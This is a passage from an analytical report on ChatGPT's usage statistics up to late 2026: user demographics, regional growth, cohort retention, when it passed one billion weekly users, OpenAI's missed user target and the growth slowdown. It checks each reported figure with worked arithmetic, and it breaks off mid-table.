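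UNU also notes that the study excludes business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who had not signed in. The sample is therefore a good guide to adults with personal accounts, but a poorer one to all weekly users.

Chatterji and colleagues found that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, and around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Seven hundred million is about 12% of the world's roughly 5.7 billion adults, so the 10% figure allows for some teenage users and for people who, as the study notes, are counted more than once.

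### Gender and age

OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names and excluded names they couldn't clearly classify. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names, according to the study as quoted in the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). Among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

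The share of users with feminine names could rise from 37% to 52% even as the number with masculine names also grew. Whatever happened to the total, the number of users with feminine names must have grown by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the number with masculine names did. If the total rose from about 100 million to 700 million, users with feminine names increased roughly tenfold and users with masculine names roughly fivefold.

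In OpenAI's Signals report of June 2026, users with feminine names were still in the majority, but the balance varied widely between countries. Feminine names led by the widest margins in countries such as Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while masculine names dominated most heavily in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI includes a country in this comparison only if it can classify at least half of active users' names there. In the first version of Signals, it classified a name only if more than 95% of the people who had it were of one gender.

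The data on age are weaker because they cover only adults who told OpenAI their age, and they count messages rather than people. In the 2025 study, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of those messages. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had expected young people to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale. If a typical user aged 18 to 25 sent twice as many messages as an older user, the group would make up only about 30% of users. Younger people may also be more willing to give their age, according to the blog post.

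According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people over 35 sent a larger share of messages in almost every country than they had a year earlier. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the increase could come from existing users over 35 sending more messages. Usage in India still skews much younger, with people aged 18 to 34 sending about 80% of the messages on personal plans, according to Free Press Journal's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding and data analysis*.

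### Countries and languages

By May 2025, ChatGPT's growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones.

The gap between poor and rich countries can widen even with a growth rate like this. Suppose use rises from 1% to 6% of adults in a poor country, and from 20% to 40% in a rich one. The poor country's growth is five times as fast, but the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 34. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recorded discussion of the study, Deming argued that such gaps can't last forever once a technology reaches 10% of the world's population. That is true in the very long run, when nearly everybody uses the technology, but 10% is far from that point.

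The June 2026 Signals report shows the same pattern continuing. Since July 2023, weekly users have increased fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The charts show only relative growth, so Africa could be growing fastest and still have fewer users than any other large region.

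More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. If teenagers and users on organisational plans have similar habits, that is more than 450 million of ChatGPT's 900 million or more users. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage growth in their share of users. According to its method notes, OpenAI compared only languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, so each of these three had at least that many. Users who write in English don't necessarily live in rich countries, since many people in India, Nigeria and Pakistan may write to ChatGPT in English.

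The data dictionary for the first version of Signals describes 16 downloadable files, which contain shares of messages and rankings but no count of users in any country. The files rank countries by messages sent per person, as does the data page that OpenAI updated in October 2026. A country can rank highly because many people use ChatGPT or because a few use it constantly, and it can fall in the ranking while its use grows, if use grows faster elsewhere. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most places in the second quarter of 2026, but the rankings don't show how many users they gained. OpenAI also infers location from internet addresses, so it can place people who use a virtual private network in the wrong country.

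India is the main exception. According to Free Press Journal, ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users there by February 2026, making India its largest market outside the United States. That was about one in nine of the 900 million users OpenAI reported at the end of that month.

The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* cites a Sensor Tower estimate that almost 90% of weekly users live outside the United States and Canada. That leaves a little over 90 million for the two countries together. But if India is second to the United States, the United States alone must have more than 100 million. The two sources are consistent only if "almost 90%" means about 88% and the United States is only slightly ahead of India. Sensor Tower may also have undercounted Americans, for example by missing people who use only the website.

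Researchers outside OpenAI have begun to collect conversations themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in those countries, who uploaded them and gave their age and gender. The researchers recruited these people through Clickworker, a website that pays for small online tasks, so the results describe online gig workers and can't show how many people in each country use ChatGPT.

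### From work to personal use

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that work messages more than tripled over that year, while other messages increased about eightfold.

Later cohorts send a slightly larger share of personal messages, but according to the study, more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts, as people who had been using ChatGPT for a while began using it more for personal matters. Deming described early users, himself included, as people who started with coding and practical writing for their jobs and then found other uses.

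"Non-work" covers a good deal besides leisure. The language model classified messages by whether they seemed related to "work/employment", so homework presumably counted as non-work. Requests for tutoring or teaching alone made up about 10% of all messages. Some work use has also left the sample, because employees' work messages are no longer included once their company buys an organisational plan.

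### More users or more messages per user?

The number of messages people send to ChatGPT can grow because more people sign up, more of the earlier users stay, or those who stay send more. To help separate these causes, researchers group users into cohorts by when they signed up, then follow each cohort over time. A cohort's weekly messages equal the number of people who signed up, times the share who are still active, times the average number of messages each active member sends that week.

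Here is an invented example with two cohorts, the second of which signs up a year after the first:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort: active members | 100 | 60 |
| First cohort: weekly messages per active member | 10 | 20 |
| First cohort: weekly messages | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Second cohort: active members | – | 200 |
| Second cohort: weekly messages per active member | – | 8 |
| Second cohort: weekly messages | – | 1,600 |
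| All weekly messages | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Average per active user | 10 | 10.8 |

The total rises by 1,800 messages. The new cohort adds 1,600, the 60 people who stayed in the first cohort add 600 by sending more, and the loss of the other 40 removes 400. The first cohort now sends 20% more messages than before, although 40% of its members have left.

In the real data, use grew within every cohort, and the earliest users still use ChatGPT the most. The study therefore gives good evidence that growth did not depend on new sign-ups alone. It gives much less evidence about how many people stayed because, as in the example, a cohort's total use can rise while members leave. Average use per active member can also rise, and the departures may even contribute to that rise if the people who leave are the ones who used ChatGPT least.

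Nearly all the growth in messages between December 2024 and July 2025 came from having more users, according to a rough estimate based on OpenAI's totals. Weekly users increased 2.3-fold, from 300 million to 700 million, while daily messages increased 2.6-fold, from 1 billion to about 2.6 billion. The average per weekly user therefore rose by only about 10%, from 3.3 messages a day to 3.7, and even that small rise is uncertain because the totals are so rounded.

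Over a longer period, heavier use contributed more to the growth in messages. Daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion in a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Daily Messages Surge Sixfold... Minor-Only Version Launching End of This Month*. Weekly users roughly quadrupled over about the same time, so messages per user rose by around 40%.

These averages probably understate how much individuals increased their use. New users send fewer messages than established users, so the average falls when many people join. In the example, the average rises by 8% while the people who stayed from the first cohort double their use.

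OpenAI attributes the increase in messages from established users to better models and to people discovering new uses. If discovery were the main cause, use should rise gradually as accounts age, whereas a better product should raise it for everyone at about the same date. The blog post notes a spike in the study's cohort chart around March and April 2025 and associates it with OpenAI's o3 model. The image generator, released in late March, is a likelier cause.

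### Does the rise after six months show that people stay?

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Whether this is evidence of loyalty depends on how OpenAI counted people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

OpenAI sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and followed them to the end of May. For each user, it compared the number of messages sent in the latest 28 days with the number sent in the first 28 days after the account opened. It excluded banned users, under-18s and anyone who sent nothing in those first 28 days. The last exclusion is hard to avoid, because including those users would mean dividing by zero, but it removes everyone who signed up and never sent a message.

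The list of exclusions doesn't include people who used ChatGPT in the first month and later left, so taken literally, they should still be in the sample, with zero messages in the latest 28 days. It is unclear from the notes whether OpenAI included those zeros in the average or calculated it only for people who were still active. The two methods would give very different averages.

Suppose ten people each send 20 messages in their first 28 days, and six of them have left by the sixth month. If OpenAI counts only active users, the remaining four need to average 30 messages each for a 50% increase, even though the group's total would fall from 200 to 120. If OpenAI counts the people who left as zeros, a 50% increase requires 300 messages in total, or an average of 75 from each of the remaining four. That increase would more than make up for the people who left, but it would not show how many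 had left, because ten people sending 30 messages each would also produce 300.

The type of average also matters. If one user goes from 2 messages to 6 and another goes from 100 to 50, their ratios are 3 and 0.5. The average is 1.75, an apparent increase of 75%, even though their combined total fell from 102 messages to 56. OpenAI's notes describe a ratio for each user but don't explain how OpenAI combined the ratios.

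The six-month figure also includes only accounts opened by about the end of November 2025, less than a quarter of the way through the sign-up window, because later accounts didn't yet have six months of data by the end of May 2026. The sixth month for these early accounts ended between mid-April and the end of May, around the time OpenAI released a new image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, so some of the increase may come from that release rather than from people getting used to ChatGPT. Results for people who signed up at other times of year would help separate these effects.

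The same report found that users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, out of 53 categories. That measure is cumulative, so someone who tries a second task and then leaves for good still counts as having doubled.

The 50% figure therefore isn't enough to establish a retention rate. At most, it shows that people who kept using ChatGPT tended to use it more, which agrees with the cohort results from 2025. Figures on cancelled subscriptions wouldn't establish the rate either, because someone who stops paying can keep using the free plan. OpenAI's report did not include a direct measure, such as the share of each month's new users who were still sending messages six months later.

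## When did ChatGPT pass one billion users, and what did OpenAI announce?

ChatGPT probably passed one billion weekly users in the first half of August 2026. OpenAI had already announced more than a billion "active users" on 31 July, but it did not say whether they all used ChatGPT or whether it had counted them over a week. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September and was still reporting that figure in early December.

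The wording changed several times during the year. The statements below come from OpenAI or its executives, except the one of 29 July, which comes from The Information, a technology news site, and is based on figures that OpenAI had shared internally.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Users of what | Period | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | More than 900 million | ChatGPT | Week | OpenAI |
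| April | Nearly a billion | ChatGPT and Codex | Week | Greg Brockman |
| 29 July | Close to a billion | ChatGPT | Week | The Information |
| 31 July | More than a billion | "Our models" | None given | Sarah Friar |
| About the end of August | More than a billion | ChatGPT | Week | OpenAI |
| 8 September | More than a billion | "Our products" | Week | Sarah Friar |
| 29 September | 1.2 billion | "Our collective" users | Week | OpenAI |
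| Early November | 1.2 billion | ChatGPT | Week | Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product |
| Early December | More than 1.2 billion | ChatGPT | Week | OpenAI, at a press briefing |

### What OpenAI announced on 31 July

The February figure is the clearest of the early ones because both the product and the period are specified. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), a funding announcement, gives ChatGPT "more than 900M weekly active users". It also gives 9 million paying business users and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex. Both groups were tiny compared with the total, so whether OpenAI included them in it made little difference at that point.

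Five months later, The Information reported that ChatGPT was "on the precipice" of a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to get there. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* dates the report to 29 July. OpenAI's latest internal figure must have been a little under a billion.

Two days later, Friar published *Building abundant intelligence* on OpenAI's website. The essay is mostly about making AI cheaper to run, but in it Friar wrote, "Our models now reach more than one billion active users". In the same sentence, Friar also cited a figure of more than two million businesses.

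Friar could have meant monthly users. ChatGPT's monthly total had almost certainly passed a billion by then, since Sensor Tower's estimate for the app alone had reached a billion in May, Gulf News reported. If Friar meant monthly users, OpenAI could have announced the milestone months earlier.

Friar may instead have been counting weekly users of all OpenAI products. ChatGPT was just short of a billion, so a few million people who used only Codex would have brought the combined total above a billion. ChatGPT itself may also have passed a billion in the two days after The Information's report, but OpenAI would then have had every reason to say so plainly.

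The best clue is the missing word "weekly", which OpenAI used in February and Friar used again in September. If the billion were a weekly figure, Friar would probably have said so, especially two days after a news story about how late that milestone was. This is only an inference from the wording, however, and Friar may have written loosely in an essay about something else.

### How news reports treated the July figure

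Most reports presented the July figure as a ChatGPT milestone or let readers assume it was one. The AFP story carried by CTV News kept Friar's phrase "active users" and explained that the figure covered all of OpenAI's interfaces. But it treated the figure as the next step after February's 900 million weekly users, although the July figure had no stated time period.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* also describes the count as covering ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Friar did not define the count that way, but mentioned demand "across ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API" just before giving the figure. The two outlets may have taken their lists from that remark, though both leave out the API.

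*출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), a report on the South Korean site iNews24, went further and added the billion to a list of ChatGPT's weekly totals, after 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. The list is also unreliable for August 2025, when it has ChatGPT passing 500 million but OpenAI was reporting 700 million.

The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), which followed The Information's report, was early even by the standard of the July post. The article itself describes ChatGPT as only "on the verge" of a billion users.

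### When ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users

About a month after Friar's essay, OpenAI said for the first time that ChatGPT specifically had one billion weekly users, in a post titled *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. ChatGPT must therefore have passed one billion between late July, when internal figures were still just below that number, and about the end of August.

The News in Data article *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, published in October, reports that OpenAI later said ChatGPT had passed a billion in August. According to its notes, the reported dates range from 6 August to a mid-August snapshot, which OpenAI confirmed on 8 September.

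These two dates don't conflict, because the total could have passed a billion a week or more before the mid-August snapshot showed it above that level. ChatGPT's growth in the spring and early summer also fits a date near 6 August. It gained about 100 million users in the 23 weeks between late February and early August, or a little over 4 million a week. At that pace, if it passed a billion on 6 August, it would have had about 995 million weekly users on 29 July, close enough to justify "on the precipice".

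An exact date would mean little, because the number of weekly users can fall when people go on holiday. ChatGPT could have passed one billion, dipped below it and passed it again within two weeks.

On 8 September, Friar wrote that "our products" reached more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses. The statement again specified weekly users but still did not name ChatGPT. The figure may have been the mid-August count, because three weeks later OpenAI's total was much higher. If users arrived at a steady rate in between, ChatGPT already had about 1.1 billion when Friar wrote.

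### What "our collective 1.2B weekly users" means

The figure of 1.2 billion first appeared at DevDay on 29 September. OpenAI wrote in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that developers could now launch their own products inside ChatGPT, to "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

"Collective" could mean that OpenAI added up the users of all its products, or that OpenAI and the developers shared the users between them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of the same page, has a phrase meaning "a total of 1.2 billion users", which favours the first reading. But it also omits "weekly", so it may not be a careful translation.

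Whichever meaning OpenAI intended, ChatGPT is probably the main product in the count, because developers who launch something inside ChatGPT can reach only people who open it.

News outlets reported the number as ChatGPT's. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, omits the word "collective" when translating the sentence and puts ChatGPT in the headline. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 三易生活, gives two separate figures from OpenAI, with more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 35 million for ChatGPT Work and Codex.

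Even if OpenAI had included all 35 million users of ChatGPT Work and Codex in the 1.2 billion, and none of them used the ordinary chatbot, the chatbot alone would still have had about 1.165 billion weekly users, which also rounds to 1.2 billion.

OpenAI kept using the number. Radar Digital reports that it appeared in material for advertisers after DevDay. In early November, Fry attributed it to ChatGPT by name in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. At the beginning of December, OpenAI told reporters at a briefing on personal AI agents that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

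### Did ChatGPT add 200 million users in two months?

Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had "gone from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, also quotes Fry as saying that ChatGPT added "roughly 100 million users in 30 days", then another 100 million in the next 30.

The interview seems to date from about 2 November. Fry made the same claim about ChatGPT's share of search at a press event that Monday, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Verge's coverage. If ChatGPT had exactly a billion weekly users sixty days before 2 November, on 3 September, and grew as Fry described, it would have had about 1.09 billion at DevDay, less than the 1.2 billion OpenAI gave.

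Rounding can only just reconcile the two:

| Weekly users, in billions | 3 September | 29 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry's pace, starting from exactly 1 billion | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Figures OpenAI gave at about the time | More than 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Most favourable rounding | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

In the bottom row, ChatGPT does gain 200 million users in the two months before the interview, but this requires the true total to have been at the edge of the rounded figure on all three dates.

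Fry's two months much more likely ended around DevDay. ChatGPT had just under a billion users on 31 July, and OpenAI put the total at 1.2 billion on 29 September, exactly 60 days later. Fry's description of the growth is about right for those dates, and only "the last two months" is wrong. Fry may have been repeating a summary that someone at OpenAI had prepared for DevDay.

If ChatGPT passed one billion users between 6 and 15 August, it gained 200 million in six to eight weeks, or between 26 and 31 million a week. That is six or seven times the pace of the previous five months. Even if the September total was 1.15 billion and OpenAI rounded it up, the gain was at least 19 million a week. The fastest earlier growth in OpenAI's totals was in February and March 2025, when ChatGPT gained an average of 18 million users a week, although it had less than half as many users then and was growing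 faster in percentage terms.

Growth seems to have slowed sharply after September. At Fry's pace, ChatGPT would have had about 1.3 billion weekly users by the time of the interview and 1.4 billion by early December. If OpenAI's figures were up to date and it rounded them the same way each time, ChatGPT gained fewer than 100 million users in the nine weeks after DevDay, or under 11 million a week.

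ChatGPT may have kept growing even though the figure didn't change. At the spring's pace of about 4 million a week, it would have gained fewer than 40 million users after DevDay, and the total could easily still have rounded to 1.2 billion. OpenAI may also have been repeating an old number. Friar did so in October 2024, when the figure of 250 million was almost four weeks old, and probably again in September 2026. OpenAI may have less reason to update the count in future, because Brockman has told employees to give more weight to a measure of expected revenue, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Bloomberg report.

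### What could have caused the rise in August and September?

Neither Friar nor Fry explained the late-summer rise. In July, Friar argued in general terms that better and cheaper models bring in more users, whose use pays for further improvements. In September, Friar praised OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, but did not connect it with the number of users.

Fry's comments on web search come closest to explaining the jump. Fry said that over the past year people had started using ChatGPT to look up many more subjects, including people, places, health and money. This could have brought occasional users back more often. But Fry was explaining why ChatGPT handled so many searches, and a habit that spread over a year is a poor explanation for a two-month jump.

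A post that Schwartz quotes also reports 250 million weekly users of ChatGPT's voice features, about a fifth of the total. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear whether voice contributed to the growth.

GPT-5.6 fits the dates better. OpenAI released it in early July in three versions, including a low-cost one called Luna. It cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, about a week before ChatGPT seems to have passed a billion users. The cut applied to the price developers pay per token, so it can't have attracted ChatGPT users directly. A cheaper model could still have attracted users if OpenAI used it to give free users better answers or higher limits. Roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users don't pay, and the free plan ran on GPT-5.5 Instant in mid-2026.

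However, GPT-5.6 Luna may not explain the rise in 2026, because it would have needed a far larger effect than GPT-5 had. After OpenAI gave GPT-5 to every free user in August 2025, ChatGPT kept gaining about 11 million users a week, as it had before.

GPT-6 Astra came later. GPT-5.6 was the newest model in Friar's July essay, and the 8 September essay led with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra close to 8 September, ChatGPT had already passed one billion users, and the new model had about three weeks to affect the total given at DevDay. GPT-6.1 Sol can't have contributed to that total, because OpenAI introduced it at DevDay.

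OpenAI's agents account for only a small part of the increase. ChatGPT Work and Codex had 35 million weekly users, less than an eighth of the 300 million users OpenAI gained between February and DevDay, and many of those 35 million were surely already using ChatGPT.

A change in how OpenAI counts could also produce a sudden jump. Between July and September, the company used four different descriptions of the people it was counting, and it was merging its products at the same time. There is no direct evidence of such a change, though, and adding the agents' users could have raised the count by at most 35 million.

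The start of the school year is a more ordinary explanation. Traffic to ChatGPT picked up in the autumns of 2023 and 2024, and schools and universities in North America and Europe reopen in August and September. But growth did not visibly speed up in the same weeks of 2025, and most of ChatGPT's users live elsewhere. In India, its largest market outside the United States, most schools start their year between April and June, and in Brazil they start in February. For the school year to explain most of the 200 million, that growth would have had to come from a minority of the countries where people use ChatGPT.

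## Did OpenAI miss its own target for one billion users?

OpenAI almost certainly missed its target. It wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, had roughly 900 million by then, and reached the goal a little over seven months late. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the target, so the evidence for it comes from news reports, but OpenAI's own published totals show the shortfall.

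### Where the target comes from

The *Financial Times* reported on 30 November 2024 that OpenAI was aiming for one billion users over the coming year. Today in the Markets reproduces the article as *OpenAI targets 1bn users in next phase of growth*. ChatGPT then had 250 million weekly users, and OpenAI planned to add more through AI agents, its own search engine and a partnership with Apple, which had begun building ChatGPT into its devices. An OpenAI investor thought the goal was "not that farfetched", since there were two billion iPhones. CNBC also mentioned the target a few days later, in a story that Newsio carried as *OpenAI's active user count soars to 300 million people per week* (2024).

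Neither article specified whether the billion users were weekly or monthly. If OpenAI meant monthly users, it probably hit the target. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so its monthly total had to be only 11% higher than that to reach one billion.

Later reports do specify weekly users. In late February 2026, The Information wrote that OpenAI's leaders "had hoped to hit" one billion by the end of 2025, but that ChatGPT had only 910 million weekly users in early February. According to *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, a Reuters summary by Mishra and Shah (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same target on 27 April, citing people familiar with the matter. The Information repeated the end-of-2025 date in its 28 July story about ChatGPT nearing a billion users, this time citing information OpenAI had shared internally.

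The two outlets agree on the number, the period and the deadline. They may have relied on some of the same sources, so their reports may not be independent. But the *Financial Times* had described much the same goal a year before anyone could have known that OpenAI would miss it, so it is very unlikely that someone invented the target afterwards.

It is less clear how firm the target was. The Information's reporters use "hoping", "expected" and "target" for the same thing. *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) is an interview with Munster, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI. He similarly said of the *Journal*'s report that it was unclear whether OpenAI had missed its projections or more ambitious stretch targets. A company expects to meet a projection, but it may set a stretch target knowing it will probably fall short.

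### Was the deadline the end of 2025 or early 2026?

The AFP story about OpenAI's 31 July announcement gives a vaguer date. The version on CTV News cites several unnamed US media outlets as reporting that OpenAI had "initially expected to reach the milestone earlier this year". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the same story under a subheading that changed this to an "early-2026 goal".

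The end of 2025 is the much better supported date. The Information and the *Journal* both got it from inside OpenAI, whereas AFP was summarising other outlets' reporting. AFP may have paraphrased The Information's story from three days earlier, which reported that OpenAI reached the milestone seven months late. Seven months before late July is the end of December, which is easy to misstate as "earlier this year".

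After missing the original deadline, OpenAI's leaders may also have expected to reach a billion users in early 2026. In February, Altman told staff in a memo that ChatGPT was again growing by 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If he meant weekly users, that rate would have taken ChatGPT from 910 million to over a billion in about a month. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would "soon" be the fastest technology platform to reach one billion weekly users. However, a revised expectation would not fit AFP's word "initially", and neither The Information nor the *Journal* describes a formal target for early 2026.

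### What OpenAI's executives predicted in public

Altman, Friar and Turley do not appear to have given the year-end date publicly in 2025. Friar came closest in the *Financial Times* article of November 2024, where she said she hoped OpenAI would be serving "millions" and perhaps "billions" of consumers in 2025, but that is too vague to count as a forecast.

Altman made a much bolder prediction in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, saying that "pretty soon, billions of people a day will be talking to ChatGPT", according to Barchart's *Billions of people a day will be talking to ChatGPT*. He set no date, and billions of daily users would be far more than a billion weekly users. In a post that month, quoted by Willison (2025), Turley predicted only that ChatGPT would reach 700 million users within a few days.

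In January 2026, just after the deadline, OpenAI wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its weekly and daily user counts "continue to produce all-time highs". This was compatible with missing the target, since any growth produces a new high.

### The *Journal*'s report of April 2026

The *Journal*'s report, by Berber Jin, was mainly about whether OpenAI could pay for the data centres it had signed up to use. It also covered the missed user target, which was already two months old.

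OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to its rival Anthropic in coding and in sales to businesses. The *Journal* also reported that ChatGPT's growth had slowed in late 2025 and that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers from cancelling.

Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors* adds that, according to the *Journal*'s sources, OpenAI also missed a yearly revenue target as Google's Gemini chatbot took market share. This is hard to reconcile with the internal documents from February, in which OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, $100 million above its forecast. The missed target may have covered only ChatGPT, or OpenAI may have set its managers a higher target than that forecast.

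Friar had told other executives that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* puts the planned spending at about $600 billion through 2030, compared with revenue of roughly $25 billion a year at the time. Munster thought the danger was smaller than it looked because, as he understood it, the contracts depended on how fast OpenAI grew.

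Quartz reports that board members had looked more closely at the data centre deals and questioned why Altman wanted more computing power while growth was slowing. Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which at times put them at odds with Altman. Altman also wanted to take OpenAI public in late 2026, but Friar reportedly preferred 2027 because the company was not ready.

Shares in companies that depended on OpenAI fell the next day. SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, lost almost 10% in Tokyo. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost about 7%. Reports of the fall at Oracle, another supplier, range from a little over 4% (Star-Telegram) to 7.7% (The Next Web), probably because they used prices from different times of day. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms,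 fell by about 1.5%, and quotes an analyst who considered the sell-off an overreaction.

These falls are weak evidence about the user target. The Information had already reported in February that OpenAI had missed it, and OpenAI had published its total of more than 900 million that same month. Investors were more likely reacting to the missed revenue targets and to Friar's worry, which bore directly on whether OpenAI's suppliers would be paid.

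### What OpenAI denied

Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement to Reuters, saying "This is ridiculous" and then that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". Some outlets treated "ridiculous" as a denial of the whole report. Fortune, for instance, listed the missed targets and Friar's warning, then wrote that Altman and Friar had called "the claims" ridiculous.

The version they gave the *Journal* was narrower. According to index.vn's *OpenAI data center plans questioned after revenue miss*, they called it ridiculous to suggest that the two of them were divided or were pulling back from acquiring computing power. The second sentence of the Reuters version is about the same two points. Neither version mentions the number of users, the target of one billion or the missed revenue targets. The statement also doesn't directly deny that Friar had worried about paying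 for future contracts. Friar could have been worried and still have agreed to buy as much computing power as OpenAI could afford.

In a separate, broader response, OpenAI told Bloomberg that the report was "prime clickbait" and that the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Disputes Growth Worries Amid Subscription Changes*. The company also pointed to growing demand from business customers and for its advertising. The Next Web observes that none of this rebuts the *Journal*'s specific claims. That is right, because a company can be doing well and still miss its targets.

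OpenAI could hardly have disputed the user figures, because four weeks before the *Journal*'s report it had written that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that a billion was still to come. Only the claim that OpenAI had wanted to reach a billion by December rests on leaks. If OpenAI had never had that target, it could easily have said so, and its silence on the point is weak evidence that the reports were correct.

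Something similar happened in December 2026, when the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below an internal forecast. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that advertising was growing quickly and new commercial opportunities were opening up, but the quoted part of the statement does not address the shortfall. Revenue was below forecast even though ChatGPT had passed its user target and had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

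### How demanding the target was

The target was ambitious when the *Financial Times* reported it, but ChatGPT stayed close to the required pace for most of 2025. To grow from 300 million weekly users on 4 December 2024 to a billion on 31 December 2025, it needed to gain an average of 12.5 million a week. It gained about 11.4 million a week up to 6 October 2025, when Altman announced that it had more than 800 million. Steady growth towards the target would have put it at about 846 million by then.

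That small shortfall meant ChatGPT had to gain 200 million users in the last 86 days of the year, or about 70 million a month. It had gained 100 million in the 63 days between 4 August and 6 October, or about 48 million a month, so it needed to add users almost one and a half times as fast. At the earlier rate, it would have ended the year with about 937 million.

In percentage terms, the required acceleration looks smaller, from just under 7% a month to just over 8%. ChatGPT had grown by more than 8% a month for much of its history, but from a far smaller base. OpenAI's totals for 2025 show it gaining users as fast as 70 million a month only during an apparent burst between February and the end of March.

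The calculation is sensitive to what "more than 800 million" meant. A higher total in October would mean both that ChatGPT had been growing faster and that it had less far to go:

| Weekly users on 6 October 2025 | Monthly gain since 4 August | Monthly gain needed by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 48 million | 71 million |
| 820 million | 58 million | 64 million |
| 840 million | 68 million | 57 million |

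The two rates are equal at about 827 million. If the true number was higher than that, ChatGPT was on course for a billion in October, and the target looks like a reasonable projection that went wrong late in the year. If the true number was close to 800 million, OpenAI needed something like another image generator craze to reach the target.

ChatGPT probably ended 2025 about 100 million weekly users short of the one billion target. The Information reported in early December that ChatGPT was nearing 900 million weekly users, and the total was only 910 million in early February 2026.

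In February 2026, OpenAI was nonetheless telling investors to expect 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* describes an earlier projection that assumed an eventual two billion. To reach 2.75 billion from 910 million, ChatGPT would have to add 30 to 40 million weekly users a month, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. That is about half the pace OpenAI had needed in the last three months of 2025, but ChatGPT would have to sustain it for four or five years.

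## What slowed growth between late 2025 and mid-2026?

ChatGPT's weekly users grew 2% to 3% a month from October 2025 to July 2026, down from about 8% in the spring and summer of 2025. Competition from Google's Gemini chatbot and users' disappointment with GPT-5 are the best-supported explanations, though neither fits the dates perfectly. A boycott over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon may also have led some users to leave, but it began after growth had slowed.

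### The size of the slowdown

Any two of OpenAI's totals give an average monthly growth rate. ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users on 6 October 2025 to 900 million on 27 February 2026, a factor of 1.125 in 144 days. An average month has 30.44 days, so the monthly factor is 1.125 to the power of 30.44/144. That is 1.025, or growth of 2.5% a month. The same method gives these rates for the other periods:

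| Period | Weekly users, in millions | Growth per month | Range allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 4 August 2025 | 500 to 700 | 8.5% | 6.0% to 8.5% |
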